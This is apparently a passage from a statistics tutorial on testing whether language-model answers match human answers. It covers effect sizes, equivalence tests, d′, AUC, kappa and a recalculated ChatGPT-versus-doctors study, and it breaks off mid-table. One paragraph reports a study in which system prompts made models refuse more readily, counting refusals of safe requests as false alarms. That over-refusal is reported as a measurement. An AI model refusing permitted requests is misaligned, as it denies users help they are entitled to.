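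Cramér's V has a different problem in a homogeneity test, where the usual formula divides X² by the total number of people and runs. With 100 people and 100 runs, the running example gives V = 0.13. With 1,000 runs at the same percentages, V falls to 0.08, and it approaches zero as more runs are added, even though the model hasn't become more human-like. Dividing X² by nm/(n + m) instead gives w = 0.25 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

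In small samples, w is too high on average. A model that matches people exactly has an average X² of k − 1, not zero. With three answers and 100 runs, its w averages about 0.13. With ten answers, it averages about 0.29. Subtracting the expected noise gives a better estimate of w²:

(X² − df) / n

In the running example, the corrected w² is (6.16 − 2)/100 = 0.042, so the corrected w is 0.20. With 1,000 runs, the corrected w is 0.24. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate of w is zero.

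A confidence interval for w shows how uncertain the estimate is. It is calculated from the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes X² when the null hypothesis is false. In the running example, the 95% interval is 0 to 0.43 with 100 runs and about 0.18 to 0.31 with 1,000. The first interval includes zero even though p is 0.046, because the test puts all 5% in one tail while the interval puts 2.5% in each. Shalizi recommends always reporting a confidence set with a p-value, to distinguish an effect that is certainly tiny from one whose size is still very uncertain.

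Readers usually find percentage points easier to interpret. In the running example, the surplus of As is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 15 points after 1,000 runs if the human proportions are exact. Percentage points also avoid a quirk of w, which gives a gap more weight when the answer is rare. If a model says yes 55% of the time and people say yes 50%, w is 0.10. If the figures are 7% and 2%, the gap is still five points, but w is 0.36.

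### Effect-size labels and minimum effects

By Cohen's conventions, a w of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. These labels can help in planning a study when nothing better is available, but they don't establish how closely a model's responses must match people's. Stefani and colleagues divided the same range more finely and put a w of 0.4 or more in the category "fail", although a w of 0.45 falls between medium and large on Cohen's scale. They describe their bands as guidance, not regulatory limits.

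How much a gap matters depends on how someone will use the model. A five-point error may be harmless in a classroom demonstration but ruin an election forecast. Comparing the gap with differences between human groups is more useful than labeling it "small" or "medium". If two age groups differ by w = 0.15 on a question, a model with w = 0.25 is further from the human average than the two groups are from each other.

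Some organisations require both a small p-value and a minimum effect size. Hosseini (2026), in *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, describes such a rule at LinkedIn, where several experiments often run on the same users. An automatic chi-squared test checks whether one experiment has changed who enters another, and Cramér's V must also be large enough to pass an "effect-size gate". In one flagged case, 96% of the control group in one experiment never entered the other, compared with 79% of the treatment group, and V was 0.262.

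Under such a rule, one of the two conditions usually makes the other redundant. With three answers and a minimum w of 0.1, any gap that passes the minimum is also significant if there are at least 600 runs, while with fewer runs any significant gap also passes the minimum. The rule also does not account for uncertainty in w. If the true w is exactly 0.1, the observed w will exceed the minimum in roughly half of large studies.

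### What a non-significant result shows

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is human-like. If a model's true probabilities were 62%, 25% and 13%, about 40% of sets of 100 runs would still give p above 0.05. The test's power, or its probability of detecting a gap of a given size, would be about 60%.

For 80% power at 2 df, the number of observations must be about 9.63/w². Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used this calculation to plan a rock-paper-scissors experiment testing whether people and models chose the three options equally often. They needed 964 trials to detect w = 0.10, the effect size they planned for in people, and 241 to detect w = 0.20, the effect size they planned for in models.

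The paper reports that its data substantially exceeded the calculated minimum number of trials. The calculation set no maximum, so trivial gaps could still become significant. The 566 GPT-5 agents played 40 rounds each, making 22,640 choices. If these were independent, a w of only 0.016 would be significant, for example if the agents chose one option 34.1% of the time instead of 33.3%. However, the choices weren't independent, because each prompt included the previous ten rounds.

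Another result from Sohail and colleagues shows how little a large p-value can establish. In a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk, GPT-5's average payoff did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.123), but the 95% confidence interval for the standardised difference ran from −0.57 to 0.05. GPT-5 may have done as well as people or more than half a standard deviation worse, a medium effect by the study's labels. Sohail and colleagues had planned this comparison to detect a standardised difference of 0.8.

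### Testing for a match

To support a claim that a model matches people, a researcher must decide how large a gap would still count as a match. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed such a tolerance zone in 1954, as Lindsay and Liu recount. Their null hypothesis is that the true distribution lies within a set distance of the human one, so rejecting it shows that the gap is larger than the tolerance. With 1,000 runs, three answers and a tolerance of w = 0.1, X² would have to exceed about 24 for rejection, instead of the ordinary test's 5.99. The running example's X² of 61.6 is well above 24, so the test still rejects.

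An equivalence test reverses this. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and a rejection supports the claim that it is smaller. The statistician Stefan Wellek developed tests of this kind for many settings, including counts compared with fixed proportions. In an approximate version based on X², the researcher rejects the null hypothesis when X² falls below the 5th percentile of the noncentral chi-squared distribution for a gap exactly at the margin. For three answers and a margin of w = 0.1, the limits are:

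| Runs | X² must be below | Chance that a perfect match passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 71 | Almost 100% |

A researcher who hopes to show a match benefits from having little data in an ordinary test, but needs a lot of it in an equivalence test. A model can also be both significantly different from people and equivalent to them, if the difference is real but smaller than the margin. With 10,000 runs and w = 0.05, for example, X² is 25 and p is 0.000004, but 25 is far below the equivalence cutoff of 71.

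The calculation is simpler for a single percentage. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin, the test supports equivalence at the 5% level. Suppose people say yes exactly 50% of the time, the model says yes in 52% of 1,000 runs, and the margin is five points. The interval for the gap runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, which is within the margin. With 52% of only 100 runs, the interval would be about −6 to 10 points, too wide to show whether the gap is within the margin.

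A small human sample can make it impossible to show that two percentages match within five points. If the 50% comes from 200 people, its sampling error alone gives a 90% interval of about 5.8 points on either side, so no number of model runs could establish the match, even if the two percentages were identical. Establishing it would take at least 271 people, and more if the runs were limited or the percentages differed.

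Sohail and colleagues used a related method to check whether simulations from their fitted psychological models reproduced the observed behaviour. They set a margin of 0.05 and accepted a match only if more than 97.5% of the distribution of differences fell within it. The simulated rate of working for people passed, at 35.2% against an observed 33.6%, but the simulated rate of switching between options for GPT-5 failed, at 42.6% against an observed 53.1%.

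The choice of margin is the weak point of all these methods. According to Lindsay and Liu, Hodges and Lehmann gave no detailed advice on it. With a wide enough margin, almost any model would pass, so the researcher has to set and justify the margin before seeing the counts. The researcher could base it on the largest error that would leave a decision unchanged, or on the usual difference between two comparable groups of people.

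### The sample size at which a misfit shows

Lindsay and Liu avoid choosing a margin by reporting how much data it takes to detect a misfit. Their "model credibility index", N*, is the sample size at which a test at the 5% level rejects the model half the time. "Model" here means a statistical model, but the index works equally well for a language model's answers.

Their main example uses the blood pressures of 1,239 women, which look close to normally distributed on a graph. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects normality with p = 0.0016. But N* is 315 for that test and 240 for the chi-squared test, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reject normality in only 13% of samples of 100. A normal curve therefore describes samples of 100 well, even though it is demonstrably wrong.

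For a goodness-of-fit test with 2 df, N* is about 4.96/w². This gives about 500 runs for w = 0.1 and about 80 for the running example. With about 80 runs, then, the test in the example has an even chance of detecting that the model's answers differ from the human frequencies. N* contains the same information as w, but a number of runs is easier to picture. It depends on the test but not on how many runs the researcher made. When Lindsay and Liu compared a logistic distribution with a normal one, N* was about 485 in a one-sample test and about 2,650 per sample in a two-sample test.

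One way to estimate N* directly is to draw many smaller samples from the data without replacement and find the sample size at which half of the samples lead to rejection. The estimate is very uncertain unless the full data set is more than ten times as large as N*, which means at least 800 runs for the running example.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, apply a similar idea to surveys in which a model replaces the respondents. If a researcher collects thousands of simulated answers, the confidence interval narrows around the model's average and excludes the human average. Using questions that people have already answered, they find the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals, widened by a fixed factor, still contain the human average on nearly all questions. They interpret this as the number of people the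 model is worth. In their illustration, where 40% of people and 60% of simulated respondents say yes, the interval excludes the human figure once there are about 18 or more simulated answers. For the same gap, N* in a yes/no test is 23.

### Many questions tested at once

Studies of language models usually ask more than one question. With 40 questions, each tested at the 5% level, a model that matches people perfectly has an 87% chance of at least one significant result.

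The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. It finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/40, and rejects every hypothesis up to that rank. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0013, 0.004 and 0.02, Bonferroni rejects two hypotheses, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

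Bonferroni or Holm is appropriate when even one false positive would be a serious problem, for example if the researcher plans to report that the model differs from people on a particular question. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable when the researcher is looking for questions to examine further. Sohail and colleagues used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.007 for seven comparisons with people and Holm's method for some of their other tests.

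The 40 results can also be informative together when few of them survive a correction. If the model matches people, the p-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and ten or more of 40 independent p-values would fall below 0.05 in fewer than one in 10,000 studies. Ten such p-values would therefore be evidence of a mismatch even if none were below the corrected threshold of 0.00125.

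None of these corrections solves the large-sample problem. At 2 df, the Bonferroni threshold for 40 questions is X² = 13.4, and with 10,000 runs per question a w of 0.037 is enough to exceed it. The share of questions on which a model fails also depends on sample size. If w were 0.1 on every question, an uncorrected test would reject the model on about 13% of questions with 100 runs each, 82% with 1,000 and practically all with 10,000. The rejection rates that Hong and colleagues found for GPT-3.5-Turbo are therefore comparable only with rates from studies that had similar numbers of people and runs. The median w over the questions, corrected for noise, would be easier to compare across studies.

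Claiming a match on all 40 questions requires a successful equivalence test on each one. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim fails if any single test fails, but they do need far more runs. With 1,000 runs per question and a margin of w = 0.1, a model that matches perfectly has a 78% chance of passing each test and almost no chance of passing all 40.

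## What matching totals cannot show about discrimination

The tests so far compare how often a model and people give each answer, regardless of which items they give it to. A model can therefore match the human total even if it cannot distinguish one kind of item from another, because its errors in one direction can cancel its errors in the other.

Suppose people and several models answer yes or no to whether each of 200 statements is true, and 100 of them are. People answer yes to 80 of the true statements and 20 of the false ones, for a total of 100, and we treat these figures as exact. Model A answers yes to 50 true and 50 false statements. Its total is also 100, so a test on the totals gives X² = 0. Model B answers yes to 91 true and 37 false statements. Its total is 128, which gives X² = 28²/100 + 28²/100 = 15.7, with 1 df and p below 0.001. The test rejects Model B, which distinguishes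 true from false statements about as well as people do, but not Model A, which doesn't distinguish them.

Model A's perfect match also depends on the mix of items. If 150 statements were true and 50 false, and the yes rates for each type stayed the same, people would say yes to 130 statements and Model A to 100, giving an X² of 19.8. With the equal mix, even a model that reversed the human pattern, saying yes to 20 true statements and 80 false ones, would have an X² of 0.

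### Hits, false alarms, d′ and the criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge distinguishes two classes from how readily the judge says yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false statements that get a yes.

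The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence for a yes, and that the judge says yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. In the simplest version, the evidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, but its mean is higher for true statements. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

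The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The human d′ is therefore 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination, and a negative d′ means the judge tends to swap the classes.

The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two means:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c indicates a tendency to say yes, and a positive c a tendency to say no. The table adds two more models, C and D, whose totals also match the human total:

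| | Yes to true | Yes to false | X², totals (1 df) | X², by class (2 df) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 20 | – | – | 1.68 | 0 |
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 112.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 91 | 37 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 1.67 | −0.50 |
| Model C | 66 | 34 | 0 | 24.5 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Model D | 94 | 6 | 0 | 24.5 | 3.11 | 0 |

Model B has almost the same d′ as people but a lower cut-off. Raising its cut-off to c = 0 would make it answer yes less often, to about 80 true statements and 20 false ones, as people do. Changing Model A's cut-off could not produce this match, because Model A answers yes at the same rate to true and false statements at any cut-off.

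The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate the two either. Model B is right on 77% of the statements and people on 80%, although their d′ is nearly equal. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate why the distinction matters with quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to report a fault. Remedies based on this explanation would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

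If a model answers yes to every true statement, z(H) is infinite and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the number of items, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5/101, or 0.995. Estimates of d′ are also subject to sampling error. With 100 items in each class, Model B's d′ has a standard error of about 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.10. The estimate is encouragingly close to 1.68, but claiming that the two values are equivalent would require more items.

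### What a test of each class adds

As with separate items, the researcher can calculate X² separately for true and false statements and add the results. For Model A, each class contributes 30²/80 + 30²/20 = 56.25, so the sum is 112.5 with 2 df, which reveals the mismatch that the totals hid.

X² doesn't show how a model's responses differ from people's. Models B, C and D have almost the same X², between 24.5 and 25.6, for three different reasons. Model B discriminates as well as people do but answers yes more readily. Model C has about half the human d′ and no bias towards either answer. Model D discriminates much better than people. X² squares each gap between the model and human counts, so a model with 14 fewer hits and 14 more false alarms than people gets the same result as one with 14 more hits and 14 fewer false alarms. The researcher needs the counts themselves, or d′ and c, to tell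 these cases apart.

### Why AUC ignores the overall answer rate

If a model gives a graded score, such as its probability of saying yes, recording only its yes or no answer discards information. The AUC uses the score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation.

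Suppose a model's yes probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for three true statements and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three false ones. The true statement has the higher probability in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model says yes three times. If a new prompt halved every probability, the model would never say yes. If another prompt replaced every probability with its square root, it would say yes five times. The AUC would be 0.89 in all three cases, because neither change affects the order of the probabilities.

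AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off moves the judge along the curve without changing the curve itself, so the AUC stays the same. The AUC also doesn't depend on how many items of each class the researcher included, since every comparison is between one item of each class. The total number of yeses depends on both the cut-off and the number of items in each class.

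If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.88 for both people and Model B, and 0.50 for Model A. Some software treats yes/no answers as scores and returns (1 + H − F)/2, which is 0.80 for people and 0.77 for Model B. This value changes with the criterion, so a report should not present it as free of response bias.

The assumption of equal standard deviations is doubtful for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured how well three small models' confidence separated their correct answers from their wrong ones. The evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions, and the estimated ratio of the standard deviations (wrong to correct) was as low as 0.52. At a ratio of 0.6, a judge with 80% hits and 20% false alarms who lowered the cut-off until false alarms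 reached 37% would have 87% hits. The judge's d′ would appear to fall from 1.68 to 1.48, although the evidence had not changed. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem when it is calculated from graded scores, and Stanislaw and Todorov generally prefer it to d′ for this reason.

The AUC doesn't measure the criterion, so two models with the same AUC can have very different yes rates. It therefore complements the test of totals but can't replace it.

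### Calibration and discrimination in clinical prediction

Medical researchers use a similar pair of measures for models that predict a patient's risk. For a yes/no outcome, the c-statistic is the same as the AUC, which is the probability that a patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who didn't. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test checks calibration, or whether the predicted risks agree with the observed frequencies.

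*The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis, describes the usual procedure for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The researchers sorted patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compared the observed rate in each group with the average prediction. The test turns these differences into a chi-squared statistic, usually with 8 degrees of freedom for ten groups. *The role of systemic immune-inflammation Index in predicting the diagnosis*, a study of severe pneumonia in children, reports a c-statistic of 0.827 and a Hosmer–Lemeshow p-value of 0.19 for the patients used to build the model, and 0.915 and 0.16 for those used to check it.

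A model can have good calibration but poor discrimination, as measured by the c-statistic, or the reverse. If 20% of patients have the outcome, a model that predicts 20% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but has a c-statistic of 0.5. A model that predicts half of each patient's true risk is poorly calibrated, but its c-statistic is unaffected because the patients' ranking stays the same. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is stricter than a comparison of overall totals because it also detects predictions that are too high for some groups and too low for others.

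Like other chi-squared tests, this one depends heavily on the sample size. Suppose the predicted risks in ten equal groups run from 11% to 29%, and the true risk is one percentage point higher in every group, too small a difference to change most doctors' treatment decisions. If the model was built without data from these patients, the test has 10 degrees of freedom. It would reject the predictions about 7% of the time with 1,000 patients, more than a third of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000.

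*Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, a study of kidney injury in sepsis, found p = 0.106 in one group of patients and p = 0.002 in another. It attributed the second result partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size and to the number of groups the test uses, and judged the calibration adequate from a plot of predicted against observed risks. That plot is more useful than either p-value, but the test's sensitivity shouldn't become a routine excuse for failing it. In small samples, the test can miss poor calibration. *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* repeats a recommendation from Hosmer and colleagues to use 500 patients, because no goodness-of-fit test was very accurate with 100. The cirrhosis study accepts calibration as good when p is above 0.05, which a small sample can't establish.

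### What prompts and temperature change

A researcher who adjusts a prompt until the model's total matches the human total may have changed only the model's criterion. Three studies from 2026 measured criterion and discrimination separately, and two found that prompts mostly affect the criterion.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested when 13 models refuse requests, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. The study used eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, each at three levels of detail. As the instructions became more specific, the average criterion (c) fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, so the models refused more readily. Average discriminability (d′) was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, with no significant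 difference. Every model had a lower criterion with instructions that emphasised refusing than with those that emphasised answering.

The type of instruction had some effect on d′, but it accounted for 8% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 29% for c. Differences between models were far larger than either effect. The evidence is weaker for the newest systems, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, also classified the responses, and the final labels agreed with a human rater's on 72 of 105.

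In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, testing each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One version of the prompt stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written, and another stated 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so the measured criterion could hardly move.

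Discrimination also changed, though less than the criterion. The average change in d′ was 0.14, in no consistent direction, and the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clear test, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ shifted reliably in three. The two measures are therefore separated well but not perfectly, and a small difference in d′ between two prompts is weak evidence that one of them improves discrimination.

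Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUC of the models' log-odds for the two answers, so it was measurable even when a model always gave the same answer. Some values were clearly negative. After assistant training, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81 on short chat messages, meaning it tended to assign higher odds of "AI" to human messages than to AI ones. A bias towards answering "human" can't cause this, because it shifts the log-odds of every text equally and doesn't change their order. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 on the same messages, so they did contain usable differences.

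Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature acts like shifting the criterion, using 168,000 answers from three models to 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its words, and the AUC measured how well this score separated correct answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion as predicted but also increased the AUC by between 0.07 and 0.15. Accuracy fell at the same time, in one case from 59% to 34%. Higher temperatures change which answers the models write, so the scores at each temperature apply to a different set of answers. The higher AUC reflects a wider spread of scores rather than an increase in the models' knowledge.

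The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and its scoring program marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong, but the point doesn't depend on either. It also applies to yes/no answers, in a different way. Suppose a model says yes to each of 100 true statements with 80% probability and to each of 100 false ones with 20% probability. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these probabilities to 67% and 33%. The expected total is still 100 yeses, but d′ falls from 1.68 to 0.86. The AUC calculated from the probabilities doesn't change, because temperature preserves their order. A researcher who tunes the temperature to match people's answers should therefore check the hit and false-alarm rates as well as the total.

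### Whether a model finds the same items hard

Even equal hit and false-alarm rates do not show whether the model is right on the same items as people. Suppose a person and a model each judge 80% of the true and 80% of the false statements correctly in a set of 200. They could misjudge the same 40 statements or have no errors in common, and X², d′ and c would be the same in both cases.

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures this agreement and corrects it for chance:

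κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Researchers call Cohen's κ "error consistency" when they apply it to whether each answer is right or wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed this measure for comparing people with image-recognition models. If a person and a model are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If all their errors coincide, κ is 1. If none do, the observed agreement is 0.60 and κ is −0.25.

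*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compared 45 vision models with ten people, explains that accuracy measures only the proportion of correct answers, while κ reflects whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for a model. Between pairs of people in the study, κ averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Agreement between people is therefore the natural standard for a model, and a κ of 1 would be an unreasonable target.

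Error consistency becomes uninformative when a model makes almost no errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that κ is always 0 if exactly one of the two judges is perfect, and undefined if both are. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the same point about models whose accuracy approaches 100%. If a person is right 80% of the time and a model 99%, κ can't exceed about 0.08, even if the person also missed every item the model missed. On tests where current models are almost always right, a low κ shows mainly that they are more accurate than people.

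Instead of comparing totals, one can correlate the model's success rate on each item with people's. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, gives the success rates of 931 students and six chatbots on 22 chemistry questions, with 20 runs per chatbot. The averages were similar, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the correlation across questions, calculated from the published rates, is −0.07. The chatbots were always right on one question that 55% of students got right, and were right 24% of the time on another that 66% of students got right. The chatbot rates pool older and newer versions, so they may not describe any single chatbot.

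*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* reported both kinds of comparison for 18 models. Larger models matched the human distribution of answers more closely, but size had no clear effect on the correlation between the model's probability of a correct answer and the share of people who were right. The correlations were strongest on one set of English reading questions, at 0.32 to 0.56. They were significantly negative on some history questions for fourth-graders, so the models tended to give the correct answer a higher probability when fewer children got the question right.

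A model can match people's most common answer without matching the distribution of their answers. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 people on 45 tasks that asked where they would click first on a screen. The model's most frequent choice was the same as people's in 71% of tasks (32 of 45), but a chi-squared test found significantly different distributions in 53% (24 of 45), so at least 11 tasks had both a matching top choice and a significantly different distribution. GPT-4.1 usually gave one element the overwhelming majority of clicks, while people's clicks were more spread out. Its responses could still be useful to a designer who only wants to know the most popular element, but not to one looking for the mistakes that a minority of users make.

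### Agreement with individuals and fit to the distribution

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so there are no hits or false alarms. If the model predicts the answers of particular people, the researcher can still measure agreement person by person. For rating scales, weighted kappa penalises a large miss more than a small one. The quadratic version is

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (expected squared error)

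The expected squared error is the squared error we would expect if the predictions were unrelated to people's answers. It equals the variance of the predictions, plus the variance of people's answers, plus the squared difference between their means.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) compared this measure with distributional fit. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted how 340 respondents in a 2022 US survey had answered two questions about vaccines, given six facts about each respondent, such as age, education and party. Respondents had used a five-point scale to say whether vaccines are safe and a three-point scale to say how much confidence they had in federal oversight of vaccine safety. Each of the six prompts put the respondent's party in one of three positions and used either a casual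 or a formal style. Huang and Lee measured fit by the Wasserstein distance, in scale steps.

With the basic prompt, Claude and Gemini gave almost the same predictions in ten repeated runs. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance-level consistency, was at least 0.97 on both questions. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 0.60 on vaccine safety and 0.77 on oversight. Consistent predictions could still be wrong. Claude predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did.

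Even so, Claude had the highest weighted kappa of the three models on that question, at 0.32. A simple statistical model that used the same six facts scored only slightly higher, at 0.34, although its average error was 0.70 scale points, compared with 0.97 for Claude. Claude picked up some of the differences between respondents but placed far too many of them at the sceptical end.

On the oversight question, the formal prompts raised Claude's weighted kappa (κ) by 0.046 on average but increased the distance between its predicted distribution and the human one by 0.036 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.066). For the other two models, the formal prompts brought the two distributions closer together. Weighted kappa could rise without better predictions because it is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the expected error. If the mean squared error is 0.6 and the expected error is 0.9, κ is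 0.33. If the predictions spread out and these errors rise to 0.7 and 1.1, κ rises to 0.36. Claude's mean squared error rose slightly, by 0.017, so the gain in κ came from a change in the spread and mean of its predictions.

The effect is small, about a tenth of Claude's original distance of 0.37, and Huang and Lee defined these comparisons after looking at the data. But it appeared with three different formal wordings when party came last in the profile. A follow-up that separated two parts of the formal prompt found that listing the respondent's details as labelled fields moved Claude's distribution closer to people's, while the formal wording moved it further away. A researcher who compared only the weighted kappa of the complete prompts would have chosen the formal one, even though its wording worsened the fit.

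### Telling model answers from human ones

Researchers also use d′ to measure how well judges can tell a model's answers from a person's. In that setting the two classes are the sources of the answers, and a low d′ means that the model is hard to distinguish from people. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding with two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Some judges had to pick the AI answer and others the human one. More than 3,800 people took part as judges, and the GPT models also acted as judges:

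| Judges | Source of the AI answers | d′, picking the AI answer | d′, picking the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5's answers much harder to identify than GPT-4's. But GPT-5 itself identified them easily, and a simple statistical classifier using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors was right 92.5% of the time. The answers therefore still differed from human ones, though people missed most of the difference. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of readout, as opposed to a failure of encoding, where the text contains no information about its source. So a d′ near 0 for one group of judges doesn't show that a model's answers follow the human distribution.

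GPT-4's d′ of −1.11 is another case of reversed discrimination. When the model had to pick the human answer, it favoured longer answers, although these usually came from the AI.

### What to report together

When the items have correct answers, the most useful figures to publish are the numbers of yeses and items in each class, for people and for the model. Readers can calculate the test of totals, the separate tests, d′ and c from these counts. The report should also give confidence intervals for d′ and c, the AUC if the model supplies graded scores, and the item-by-item agreement between the model and people, alongside the agreement among people. If each item was run several times, resampling whole items gives suitable intervals.

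Pooling answers across people can understate the human d′. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 2, but one says yes very readily (c = −1) and the other very reluctantly (c = 1). Their pooled answers have 74% hits and 26% false alarms, which gives a d′ of only 1.28. A model with that d′ would seem to match people but would discriminate less well than either of them. With individual data, the researcher can calculate d′ for each person and average the results.

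Fit and discrimination can then match or differ in four combinations. "Match" here means that the gap passes an equivalence test.

| Totals | Discrimination | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Matches | The model resembles people in both respects on this mix of items. Item-by-item agreement shows whether it also makes the same errors. |
| Match | Differs | The matching total comes from errors that cancel, as for Models A and C, or from better discrimination than people's, as for Model D. It may disappear with another mix of items. |
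| Differ | Matches | The criterion is the likely cause, as for Model B. A different prompt or cut-off may correct it, which the researcher should confirm on new items. |
| Differ | Differs | Changing the criterion could at most repair the total. The separate hit and false-alarm rates show whether the model is worse than people or better. |

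## A published comparison of ChatGPT and medical residents, recalculated

In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) used the goodness-of-fit test to study whether misleading information affects ChatGPT's diagnoses as much as doctors'. They compared ChatGPT 4.0 and 3.5 with 265 medical residents (doctors in specialist training) who had taken part in five earlier experiments in the Netherlands. Much newer models have replaced both versions, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still a useful example of the test because its tables contain enough detail to reproduce every statistic.

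### The five experiments

The experiments used 42 vignettes, each a short written description of a real patient's history, symptoms and test results. Every patient had a confirmed diagnosis. The residents wrote down the most likely diagnosis, and each experiment compared their accuracy with and without something that might mislead them.

In three experiments, the misleading information was part of the vignette. *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014) gave 72 residents 12 cases, some of which had a prominent detail near the beginning or end that pointed to the wrong disease. For example, one patient with stomach cancer smoked, took anti-inflammatory drugs and had a father with a stomach ulcer, which led some residents to diagnose an ulcer. The other two experiments described the same patients as either neutral or disruptive, such as aggressive or distrustful. One tested 63 family-medicine residents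 on six vignettes. The other, *Why patients’ disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues, 2016), tested 74 internal-medicine residents on eight.

In the remaining two experiments, the misleading information came before the vignettes. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), residents evaluated diagnoses for six patients, then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but involved different diseases. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they diagnosed two cases that looked like the disease they had read about and two that looked like the other one, mixed with four unrelated cases.

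Schmidt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same vignettes and scored each diagnosis as right or wrong. They repeated this 50 times, as Jarou and colleagues had done with exam questions in emergency medicine, because the chatbot doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. The residents' accuracy served as the expected data:

| Experiment | Condition | Residents | Residents' accuracy | ChatGPT 4.0's accuracy |
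|---|---|---|---|---|
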